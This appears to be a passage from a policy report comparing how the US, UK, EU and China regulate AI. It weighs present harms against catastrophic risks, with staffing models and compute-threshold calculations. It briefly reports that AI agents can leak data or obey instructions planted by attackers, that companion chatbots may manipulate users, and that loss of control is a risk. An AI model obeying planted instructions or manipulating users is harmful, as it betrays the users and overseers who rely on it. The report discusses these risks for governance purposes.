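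Companies that want one national standard complain that state laws form a patchwork. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association pointed to some online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A company can't easily obey both rules. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

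The complaint is weaker for frontier laws. California and New York use the same compute threshold and definition of a critical incident, and a developer that meets New York's shorter reporting deadline also meets California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American and international frontier rules repeatedly contain the same four measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The original FRONTIER Act would therefore override the state laws that differ least from each other and leave the more varied ones in place. A better reason for a national frontier law is that a catastrophe would affect more than one state.

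Fiefia, who took part in the same debate, would divide the work that way, with states handling children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This lets states experiment where mistakes are easy to correct. But it provides no protection against catastrophic risks until Congress acts, so overriding the state frontier laws before then would leave a gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore argues that states should keep their full powers until a strong federal system is working. After that, it would let federal law override state law only on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

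As a compromise, Trahan's revision would make federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws remain in force. Somebody would still have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, a state law that required incident reports within a day but no audits would be stricter than the federal bill in one way and weaker in another.

### The United Kingdom

In 2023 the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge decisions. Prabhakar and colleagues give as examples the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Each regulator relies on the powers it already has, and none is responsible for AI in general.

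Separate laws work best where one regulator already knows the industry. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises lenders, so it can handle a biased credit model as it would other mistreatment of customers. Hiring has no such regulator. A woman rejected by a hiring tool because of her sex could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office about the use of her data, ask the Equality and Human Rights Commission for help, or bring a claim before an employment tribunal. Each could help her but would see only part of the problem, and she would first have to suspect that the tool was biased.

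The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to work on severe risks. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its public remit to serious security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The new remit includes fraud and child abuse, which are happening now, so it doesn't match the division between present harms and catastrophic risks. The government dropped bias because it did not consider bias a security matter. Job applicants lost no legal protection, since the institute never had power over employers, but they may have lost the attention of many of the government's best specialists in testing large models. The regulators who deal with discrimination have to find that expertise elsewhere.

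The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model. If its tests revealed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and ministers, but no British AI statute would let it block the release. Britain's regulators have legal powers over many ordinary uses of AI, but the institute that tests for severe risks has no legal power to act on what it finds.

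On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one framework in two senses, a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can't oblige ministers to agree, and the government's AI update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI. A single regulator could take up cases like the rejected applicant's and also regulate frontier models. But it would combine the same kinds of jobs that the Financial Services Authority failed to balance, and it would still need the financial and medical regulators' knowledge of their fields.

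### China

China had not enacted a general AI law by mid-August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Its binding rules have come in stages:

- In 2022 it issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters images, sound and video.
- In 2023 it issued measures on generative AI services offered to the public, including duties on training data and security assessments.
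- In September 2025 it began to require both visible labels and hidden markers on certain AI-generated content.
- In January 2026 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI.

The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote or co-wrote many of these rules. China therefore has many legal instruments and one leading regulator, almost the reverse of the EU's arrangement. Because the agency also controls online content, its security assessments are partly about whether a model produces politically forbidden content, which is neither a present harm in the usual sense nor a catastrophic risk.

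In July 2026, China brought in measures on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like chatbots. Zhao explains in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier rules on generative AI concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on ethics, agents or human-like chatbots. Open-source agents had been spreading rapidly since late 2025, and security researchers showed that agents could leak company data, expose passwords or obey instructions that an attacker had planted. There were also fears that emotional chatbots could manipulate users or make them dependent, especially children and older people.

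China's government took well under a year to respond to the spread of agents. It had also been quick in 2023, when its generative AI measures took effect about nine months after ChatGPT came out. Separate rules are faster to write than a general law, but China's speed also depends a good deal on its political system. Officials don't have to win over an opposition party, and companies have little chance of defeating a rule in court. A democracy that copied the form of China's rules might not act as quickly.

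The rules also overlap. A company that offers a companion chatbot able to make videos might have to follow the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling and human-like chatbots. Because one agency is responsible for many of these rules, it can settle contradictions more easily than four agencies could. But Prabhakar and colleagues warn that spreading duties across so many instruments makes the limits of the whole system harder to see. Less information about enforcement is also public in some sectors than in others, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the rules work.

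China's binding rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Many of them might not apply to a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses catastrophic risks, but it is not binding.

### Speed and clear purpose against gaps and overlap

These systems are hard to compare by results because most of the rules are new. Prabhakar and colleagues propose scoring each country's official AI documents from 1 to 5 on a long list of questions, grouped into five equally weighted categories. They stress that the scores describe what the documents provide, not whether anyone enforces them or people are safer. Among the few sample scores they publish, the EU's and South Korea's AI laws get 5 for legal force, and Singapore's voluntary framework gets 2. These scores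 confirm that statutes bind companies and guidance doesn't, but they don't show whether one statute is better than several.

Their method reveals two problems with comparing joint and separate systems. First, an overall score can hide a neglected risk. A country that scored 5 on catastrophic and other serious risks, 1 on individual rights and 3 on everything else would average 3, the same as a country that scored 3 throughout. Second, the method leaves out state laws unless an evaluator decides to include them. Without them, the United States would get no credit for SB 53 or Colorado's act, which are among its most important rules.

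The evidence that separate laws let legislators act faster is mixed. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risks, and didn't have to reopen its deepfake rules to do so. But the EU also moved quickly when it banned sexual deepfakes by amending a statute that covers both present harms and catastrophic risks. Political agreement seems to affect speed more than the number of laws does.

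Separate laws have a stronger advantage when politicians change their minds, because changing one law can leave the other in place. Colorado rewrote its discrimination act without affecting California's frontier law, and the FRONTIER Act would override state frontier laws while leaving most rules on present harms alone. In the EU, a single amending law can change both sets of rules. Kolt's argument for measures that are unlikely to fail together therefore supports separate statutes, as long as each has its own supporters and enforcement budget.

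The main disadvantage of separate laws is that nobody has to check for gaps between them. When laws duplicate duties, companies notice the extra expense and complain, so legislators hear about it. But people harmed by a chatbot's medical advice might not know that others were harmed in the same way. Cumulative effects, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs, are even easier to miss, because legislators write each law for a particular product, decision or type of model.

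## How should a regulator divide its attention?

AI regulators have too few staff to deal with every risk, whether they enforce one law or several, so somebody has to decide how many people work on biased hiring tools and how many on frontier models. Assessing both kinds of risk with the same method, the third meaning of "one framework", should make that decision easier. A single regulator would need such a method most, but a government with several regulators faces the same choice when it sets their budgets.

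### One matrix for all AI risks

Many companies manage small, frequent risks alongside rare, ruinous ones. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think that people who disagree about AI should borrow these companies' methods, such as the risk matrix, a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively give human extinction from runaway AI a low likelihood and a very high impact, and they give bias and discrimination an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact.

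Sætra and Danaher also borrow two principles from the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. Proportionality means the effort spent on a risk should reflect its size. Alignment means an organisation should consider its risks as a whole, so that its responses fit together. They imagine a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another worries that the business cannot survive with such high carbon emissions. Sensible managers would prepare for both.

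Once a risk is on the matrix, the standard options are to tolerate it, treat it (reduce it), transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could accept the 2023 statement on extinction as a fair warning and still tolerate the risk for now. The pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted would have terminated an activity for six months. Governments have fewer options, because a risk that one company transfers to another usually stays within the same society.

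This approach could improve the debate over whether catastrophic risks distract from present harms. Critics could argue that their opponents overestimate the likelihood of extinction, a claim both sides can discuss, instead of questioning their opponents' motives.

But a risk matrix is a poor tool for setting budgets. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than one in ten. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rank a smaller risk above a larger one, an error that *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls "risk inversion".

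A made-up example shows how this could happen with AI. Officials score each risk's likelihood and damage from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A likelihood above 25% scores 5, and one between 0.2% and 1% scores 2. Damage between $100 million and $1 billion scores 3, and anything above $10 billion scores 5.

| | Biased hiring software | Frontier model disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood this year | 90% (score 5) | 0.5% (score 2) |
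| Damage | $200 million (score 3) | $1 trillion (score 5) |
| Matrix score | 15 | 10 |
| Expected loss | $180 million | $5 billion |

The matrix ranks the hiring software first, although the expected loss from the disaster is almost 28 times as large. This is partly because the top damage score has no upper limit, so a $20 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss get the same score.

Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when the likelier risks tend to be less severe, because officials could do better by choosing at random. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this pattern is quite common. AI risks fit it closely, since they range from everyday bias to very unlikely disasters. Cox also warned that two people can give the same risks opposite ratings, because the categories require subjective judgement. He still thought organisations could use matrices with caution if they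 explained the judgements behind them. That would suit Sætra and Danaher's main purpose of getting the two camps talking.

Another objection is that choosing what to rank is political. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some people reject the idea of an objective risk, and that focusing on certain risks favours certain perspectives. If officials list bias in hiring, lending and policing as three separate risks, each will look smaller than a single combined risk would. Listing extinction at all makes it a normal subject for government. Sætra and Danaher also doubt that some critics, such as Bender, would agree to fill in a matrix with people who warn about extinction, because these critics distrust them so much.

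Sætra and Danaher suggest separating disputes about how likely and how bad a particular risk is from disputes about the political effects of discussing it that way. This makes the argument clearer but doesn't settle who writes the regulator's list of priorities. A regulator can't avoid the problem by refusing to write one, because its staffing will reveal its priorities anyway. It can at least publish the list, explain what it left out, and let outsiders propose additions.

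### Sorting by urgency instead of likelihood

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences, and avoids likelihoods almost entirely. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads, and how long officials have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last, and whether anyone could reverse it. The report was led by Zeng Yi, who works in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had co-written the 2019 article against dividing the two camps.

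| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Rapid response | Incident reports, coordination between platforms, warnings and remedies for victims |
| Lower, because effects build up slowly | Widespread | Long-term monitoring | Tracking effects on different groups and occupations, then adjusting training and teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Tests for dangerous abilities, delayed release, ways for people to take over |
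| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review, user feedback |

A risk can move between categories. A faulty hiring tool at one small employer probably needs only routine management. If hundreds of employers adopt the tool within a month, it needs a rapid response.

This has one important advantage over a matrix because it gives cumulative effects their own category and type of work. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline. The Bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how companies hire. A regulator that relied on complaints would probably have missed the pattern, because a young person who never gets an interview has nobody obvious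 to complain about.

Urgency is a less suitable test for catastrophic risks. Two officials could agree on how severe a loss of control would be and still classify it differently because they disagree about when it might happen. An official who expects it in three years would put it under safeguards before deployment, while one who expects it in thirty could put it under long-term monitoring, which assumes that there is plenty of time. The report's summary avoids this problem by recommending safeguards wherever consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, and a regulator would do better to follow that recommendation.

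The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension and describes its judgements as qualitative, which is honest given the evidence. But a regulator with 100 staff could agree with every entry in the table and still not know whether to assign ten people or sixty to frontier models.

The report also examines how well prepared 24 countries are. Researchers looked for public evidence of 22 kinds of arrangement, up to the end of August 2026, and rated each on a five-level scale. They described the top two levels as "relatively stable arrangements".

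| Arrangement | Countries in the top two levels, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Detecting and monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling deployment and reducing risks | 5 |

Many of these governments can write standards and watch for trouble, but few have stable ways to learn about particular incidents or stop a dangerous deployment. The first gap hinders rapid response and the second hinders safeguards before deployment, so neither present harms nor catastrophic risks are well covered. The figures are approximate because the researchers may have missed some arrangements. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and those were better prepared overall, so the rest of the world is probably less ready than the table suggests.

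### How to divide 100 staff

A hypothetical example shows what a regulator would have to know before it could put a number on how to divide its attention. In this example, the regulator has 100 staff, and present harms cost $1 billion a year. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is also $1 billion a year.

A team of n people removes a share of a risk equal to 1 − e^(−n/k), where k measures how hard the risk is to reduce. A team of k people removes about 63%. Each extra person achieves less than the one before, because the first people take the easiest work. Suppose k is 20 for present harms and 60 for catastrophe, which is harder to reduce because officials can't learn from repeated cases.

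The best division is the one where nobody could do more good by changing teams. If x people work on present harms, one more person there saves roughly (1/20)e^(−x/20) billion dollars a year. One more person on catastrophe saves roughly (C/60)e^(−(100−x)/60) billion, where C is the expected yearly cost of the catastrophe in billions. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives:

x = 25 + 15 ln(3/C)

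When C is 1, x is about 41, which leaves 59 people for the catastrophe. If the regulator hired people one at a time, the first person on present harms would save about $49 million a year, against $17 million for the first person on catastrophe, so the first 22 people should work on present harms. By then, the easy work on present harms has run out, and the next person would save as much on either team. After that, three of every four new people should join the catastrophe team, because the savings from each additional person fall a third as fast there.

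The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Staff on present harms | Staff on catastrophe | Share of present harms removed | Share of catastrophic risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 76 | 24 | 98% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 59 | 87% | 63% |
| 1% | 7 | 93 | 30% | 79% |

Every tenfold change in the probability of catastrophe moves about 35 people between present harms and catastrophic risks. The difficulty of the work matters less. If k for the catastrophe were 200 instead of 60, the division at a 0.1% chance would be 51 and 49. Disagreement about staffing is therefore likely to come mostly from disagreement about the probability, which is also the number people know least about.

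The example supports Sætra and Danaher's principle of proportionality, as long as officials apply it to estimated costs and not to matrix scores. Dividing staff in proportion to expected cost would give present harms 91, 50 and 9 people in the three cases, which is at most $14 million a year worse than the best division.

The calculation assumes that staff can switch between teams, although an expert on employment statistics may know nothing about pathogens. It assumes that no measure helps with both risks, whereas audits and whistleblower protection can. Finally, it assumes that the regulator knows how much its work achieves, which it could hardly ever check for a rare disaster. It also leaves out cumulative effects.

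The 0.1% is also only an assumption, and some experts would call it low. The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave most of its risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, or about 2.1% a year. Even at a loss of only $100 billion, the panel's financial threshold for a catastrophe, one such risk would have an expected cost of about $2.1 billion a year. The formula would then assign 30 people to present harms and 70 to catastrophic risks.

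### What expected cost leaves out

At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the calculation assigns only seven people to present harms, and 70% of the damage continues. This may be unfair to the people AI is hurting now. A woman whom a hiring tool rejects because of her sex still has a legal right to equal treatment, even if officials become more worried about something else. Measuring harm in money can also be unfair, because if officials count lost earnings, rejecting a cleaner counts as less harm than rejecting a lawyer.

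A regulator could allow for this by giving present harms extra weight. Doubling their weight in the formula assigns about ten more staff to them, whatever the probability of catastrophe. How much weight they deserve is a moral question, and the victims of a future catastrophe, many of whom would be people alive today, also have a claim to protection.

However, irreversibility is a reason to give extinction risks more attention. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a government minister pointed out that economists usually study shocks that people recover from, such as recessions, floods and wars. The $1 trillion disaster in the example is also recoverable, since it is only about 1% of what the world produces in a year. Extinction allows no recovery, and no sum of money properly represents the death of everyone.

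Even recoverable catastrophes vary enormously in size. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) describes their distributions as "fat-tailed", meaning that a few may be far worse than the rest. Suppose that nine in ten AI catastrophes would cost $1 trillion and the tenth would cost $50 trillion. The average is then $5.9 trillion. At a 0.1% yearly chance, the formula assigns 85 people to catastrophe, instead of the 59 it would assign if the regulator planned only for the typical disaster.

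The probability of catastrophe is very uncertain. Suppose officials think that 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible. Expected cost depends on the average of the three, which is 0.37%, and the formula assigns 22 people to present harms and 78 to catastrophe. Most of that average comes from the highest estimate. If officials discarded it as mere opinion, as Loi and colleagues might want, the average would fall to 0.055% and the split would be about 50 and 50. Including one pessimistic expert's estimate therefore moves about 28 people from present harms to catastrophe, which is a good reason to make officials publish whose estimates they used.

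Underestimating the risk costs more than overestimating it. If the regulator staffs for a 0.1% chance and the truth is 1%, it loses about $1 billion a year compared with the best division. If the truth is 0.01%, it loses only about $75 million. Price points out that institutions that can't avoid mistakes treat some as worse than others. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse, and criminal courts would rather acquit some guilty people than convict an innocent one. He adds that risk management can't avoid contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

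The basic calculation ignores that officials can also reduce their uncertainty. Finding out which of the three probabilities was correct before assigning anyone would be worth about $200 million a year on average, enough to justify taking about a dozen people off other work to find out. Officials can't know the probability for certain, but tests of frontier models, reports of near misses and studies of how developers use their own systems could all narrow the range.

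The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. The report is a scientific review supported by more than 30 countries, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for better evidence, the danger may arrive first. A regulator can reduce this dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence and are easy to undo, such as compulsory tests and incident reports. A permanent ban on a type of model should require much stronger evidence. But if the first clear evidence of a danger would be the catastrophe itself, the regulator will have to take some expensive precautions before it has clear evidence.

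### Why rare disasters need someone to speak for them

Even a regulator with good estimates may not follow them, because few people demand protection from events that have never happened. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) identified three causes of this neglect. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember examples, and they have no examples of an unprecedented disaster to remember. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so a million deaths may trouble them little more than a thousand. Finally, the threat of punishment deters too little, because a large enough disaster may destroy both the people responsible and the courts that would punish them.

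Wiener thought the inability to learn from experience was the best argument for acting in advance, stronger than uncertainty in general. Officials are also uncertain about how a new hiring rule will work, but they can correct it next year.

Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about very rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more about familiar and vivid dangers. If he is right, a regulator that followed public concern would assign too few people to catastrophe, while one that followed only experts would depend heavily on which experts it chose. He warned that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. For example, a rule that left only two companies able to train frontier models might make accidents less likely but an abuse of power more likely.

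Counting incidents would not correct the neglect. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news, which grew from about 2,700 entries in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. That rise may justify more staff for fraud and deepfakes, although it partly reflects how much journalists write about AI. Like the injury rates that the Baker Panel criticised at BP, it is a poor measure of the chance of a catastrophe.

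The British government makes its officials think about risks that generate no complaints by keeping national registers of them. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks, from chronic risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Officials place acute risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact. They assess chronic risks by a different method in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (UK Government, 2025), which covers 26 of them. The officials responsible for an acute risk must also show how chronic risks could make it worse. For instance, AI could make a cyberattack on the water supply easier.

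Listing chronic risks separately makes sense for cumulative effects. A slow loss of public trust doesn't happen on a particular date, so officials can't give it a yearly probability. But the government lists AI as a whole among the chronic risks, and loss of control could be sudden. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that another register, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers the full range of AI risks, including loss-of-control scenarios. This closes the gap if emergency planners use that register.

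The acute matrix would not help much with staffing in any case. Its lowest likelihood band covers every risk with less than a 0.2% chance over five years, or roughly 0.04% a year. In the staffing example, a 0.04% chance would justify assigning 45 people to catastrophe and a 0.002% chance would justify none, yet both would fall into the same band. The register also uses "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which leave out highly unlikely extremes. That works for deciding how many water tankers to buy, but it could exclude the worst AI risks before anyone had assessed them.

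### Guaranteed minimums or case-by-case priority?

A regulator could decide each case on its merits and move staff wherever they would do the most good. This works well when circumstances change quickly. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a flexible agency could have moved staff from hiring tools to frontier models within days. But most incoming cases concern present harms, so work on catastrophic risk tends to lose staff gradually, without anyone deciding to cut it. At Britain's Financial Services Authority, prudential supervision also lost out to everyday work, partly because managers chose to give it a low priority.

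A legislature could instead guarantee each kind of risk a minimum number of staff. In the staffing example, suppose the minimum is 20 of the 100 people. At a 0.01% or 0.1% chance of catastrophe, this changes nothing, because the best division already gives both teams more than 20. At a 1% chance, it moves 13 people to present harms and reduces the regulator's total benefit by about $180 million a year, or 2%.

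Neglect costs much more. If complaints gradually led the regulator to move all 100 people to present harms while the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, it would lose about $500 million a year, a third of its total benefit. A low minimum therefore protects against a serious mistake at little cost. It also answers part of the fairness objection, because people suffering present harms would keep some protection however frightening the forecasts became.

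A high minimum, such as 50 people for each side, is harder to defend because it would prevent the regulator from acting on new evidence. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, it would also cost about $1.6 billion a year. Managers would have a reason to relabel their work, too. If a fraud team called itself a cybersecurity team, the agency could report that it had met its minimum for catastrophic risk without examining any frontier models. The law should define the minimum by tasks as well as job titles, for example by requiring a fixed schedule of inspections.

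A regulator needs to reserve a small minimum staff, perhaps five or ten people, to monitor cumulative effects on employment, education and public trust. These effects produce neither a queue of complaints nor a frightening scenario, so a regulator that set priorities case by case would probably put them last every time. It can't use the formula to calculate how many people to reserve, because nobody knows how much damage such monitoring prevents.

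The agency could assign the rest of its staff, about half of the 100 in this example, based on current evidence. In an emergency, the head of the agency might also need to borrow people from the guaranteed teams. The law could allow this for three months if the agency published the reason and their return date. Without a fixed date, the loan could easily become permanent, because there will almost always be a backlog of complaints.

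## How can the risk categories be kept up to date?

Reserving staff for frontier models achieves little if the law's definition of a frontier model is out of date. This can happen quickly. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the European Commission proposed an AI Act that did not mention general-purpose models. Governments have four main ways to revise their categories:

- Legislators can delegate to an agency the power to amend specified parts of a law.
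- A law can require officials to review its definitions on a schedule.
- Officials can publish guidance that does not bind anyone and reissue it as AI changes.
- Legislators can write duties in advance that start when a test result or an incident meets a stated condition.

How the categories are updated matters most for a single statute, because an outdated definition in it can affect both present harms and catastrophic risks. It also matters for a shared method of assessing risk, since officials can't assess a risk that isn't on their list.

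### Delegated powers in the EU

The European Commission can change some parts of the AI Act by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the national governments normally have three months to object, and an objection from either stops the change. Changing other parts of the Act requires a new law. The last column of the table lists the reviews that legislators scheduled in 2024.

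| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Parliament and national governments, by a new law | Yearly check by the Commission |
| High-risk uses within a listed area, such as employment | Commission, by delegated act | Yearly check by the Commission |
| The list of high-risk areas | Parliament and national governments, by a new law | By August 2028, then every four years |
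| The threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | Whenever technical progress makes it necessary |
| The status of one model below the threshold | Commission, by its own decision | At the developer's request, after at least six months |

Amending the Act through legislation isn't always slow. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the Omnibus added two prohibitions to the Act, which took a full legislative procedure.

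The Commission has limited power to add high-risk uses. Under the European Union's *Article 7*, it can add a use only if the use falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. Suppose schools start to use software that predicts which pupils will drop out, and it wrongly steers poorer children away from university. The Commission could probably add this use within months, because education is a listed area. Companion chatbots like the one in the Garcia case don't clearly belong to any of the eight areas, so the Commission would probably have to ask for a new law to cover them, even if they harmed many users.

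Cumulative effects fit even less well. A gradual loss of entry-level jobs may not violate anyone's rights, and each use of AI may cause too little of it to meet the second condition.

The Commission does not appear to have added any high-risk uses so far. The Omnibus seems to have postponed the Commission's power to add them, along with the duties on hiring tools, since the current text of the EU's article gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for listed uses. The Commission must also adopt new delegated acts by 2 August 2027 to limit some high-risk duties on products such as lifts where other EU laws protect people equally well. These limits must not reduce overall protection, and it is reasonable to spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork. But the deadline for limiting these duties falls four months before the Commission can add uses to the list.

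For general-purpose models, the Commission can amend the compute threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, though it apparently hasn't done so yet. It can also designate individual models. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or should count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model. This is the most flexible of the EU's powers, but it depends on the panel hearing about a model that its developer had no duty to report.

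### How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach at the start takes 10^25 / r^t FLOP after t years. A new model can therefore be well below the threshold and still be as capable as older models that were above it.

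The usual estimate of r comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The table also includes a sixfold rate, slightly faster than the top of that range.

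| Yearly fall in computation needed | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP |

A threshold meant to track a fixed capability would be about nine times too high after two years at the threefold rate, and 36 times too high at the sixfold rate. By the end of a four-year review cycle, it would be 81 times too high at the threefold rate and almost 1,300 times too high at the sixfold rate.

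These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute a model needs to help with a weapon might fall at a different rate. Much recent progress has also come from extra training after a model has learned to predict text, and from letting models think for longer before they answer. The estimate mostly leaves out both, so the current rate could well be higher.

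The Commission should raise the threshold if its purpose is to cover only the most capable models of the day, because developers use much more computation for their best models every year. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, very few models had reached it, but Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation, counted more than 30 in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*. If the purpose is instead to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, the Commission should lower the threshold.

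The AI Act's wording mostly supports raising the threshold, because it ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the danger from older capabilities remains when better models come out. Suppose the ability to help design a virus first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the threefold rate, a model with the same ability would fall below the EU's current threshold in a little over two years, about when many more companies could afford to train one.

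A single number can't identify both frontier developers and models with dangerous abilities. A regulator could use computation or spending to identify the developers, and raise the figure as the frontier moves. It would need a separate test for particular dangerous abilities, which would apply to any model however little computation went into it. The World Internet Conference avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by capability, with no fixed amount of computation. That definition works in a report but is harder to put into law, because a company needs to know before it starts training whether the law will apply.

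### Scheduled review in California

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still cover the models and companies they were meant to cover. It must look at thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

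These are sensible criteria, and they explain why legislators keep using computation despite its faults. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before paying for the run, but may not know what the model can do until months later.

The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it. New Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not take effect before January 2028. At the threefold rate, a threshold based on the department's evidence would by then be three times too high for a fixed capability. The department could allow for this by recommending a lower threshold or one that changes each year.

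The review also covers who must obey SB 53 but not which risks the law addresses, because the definition of catastrophic risk isn't one of the three reviewed. In the earlier example, SB 53 did not apply when a chatbot's wrong medical advice killed 60 people over a year, because the deaths had no single cause of the kind the law lists. The department would not have to mention this gap in its annual reviews.

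Still, a scheduled review requires someone to look at the definitions even when nothing has gone wrong. An agency with only a delegated power to update them can put off using it for years, and outsiders may not know whether it decided that no change was needed or never considered one.

### China's yearly guidance

China has updated its risk categories fastest, through a non-binding document. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 a year later, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

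| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Flaws within AI systems; risks from their use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment | Keeps all three |
| Weapons misuse | Mentioned briefly | Says that extremists and terrorists may acquire weapons knowledge through AI | Adds a call for shared international norms on catastrophic risk |
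| Labour effects | A vague remark about changing views of employment | Expects much lower demand for traditional labour | Keeps the category of wider social effects |
| Loss of control | Mentioned as a future possibility | Says humans should keep the final decision; suggests emergency shut-offs | Makes prevention one of five governing principles |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a long appendix |

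Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered all three of this report's kinds of risk, though in different words. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe its new material on employment, weapons and loss of control as a significant change. The framework also warned that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create, a cumulative effect that many lists leave out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that this version introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. Officials are supposed to assign a level based on what the AI is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

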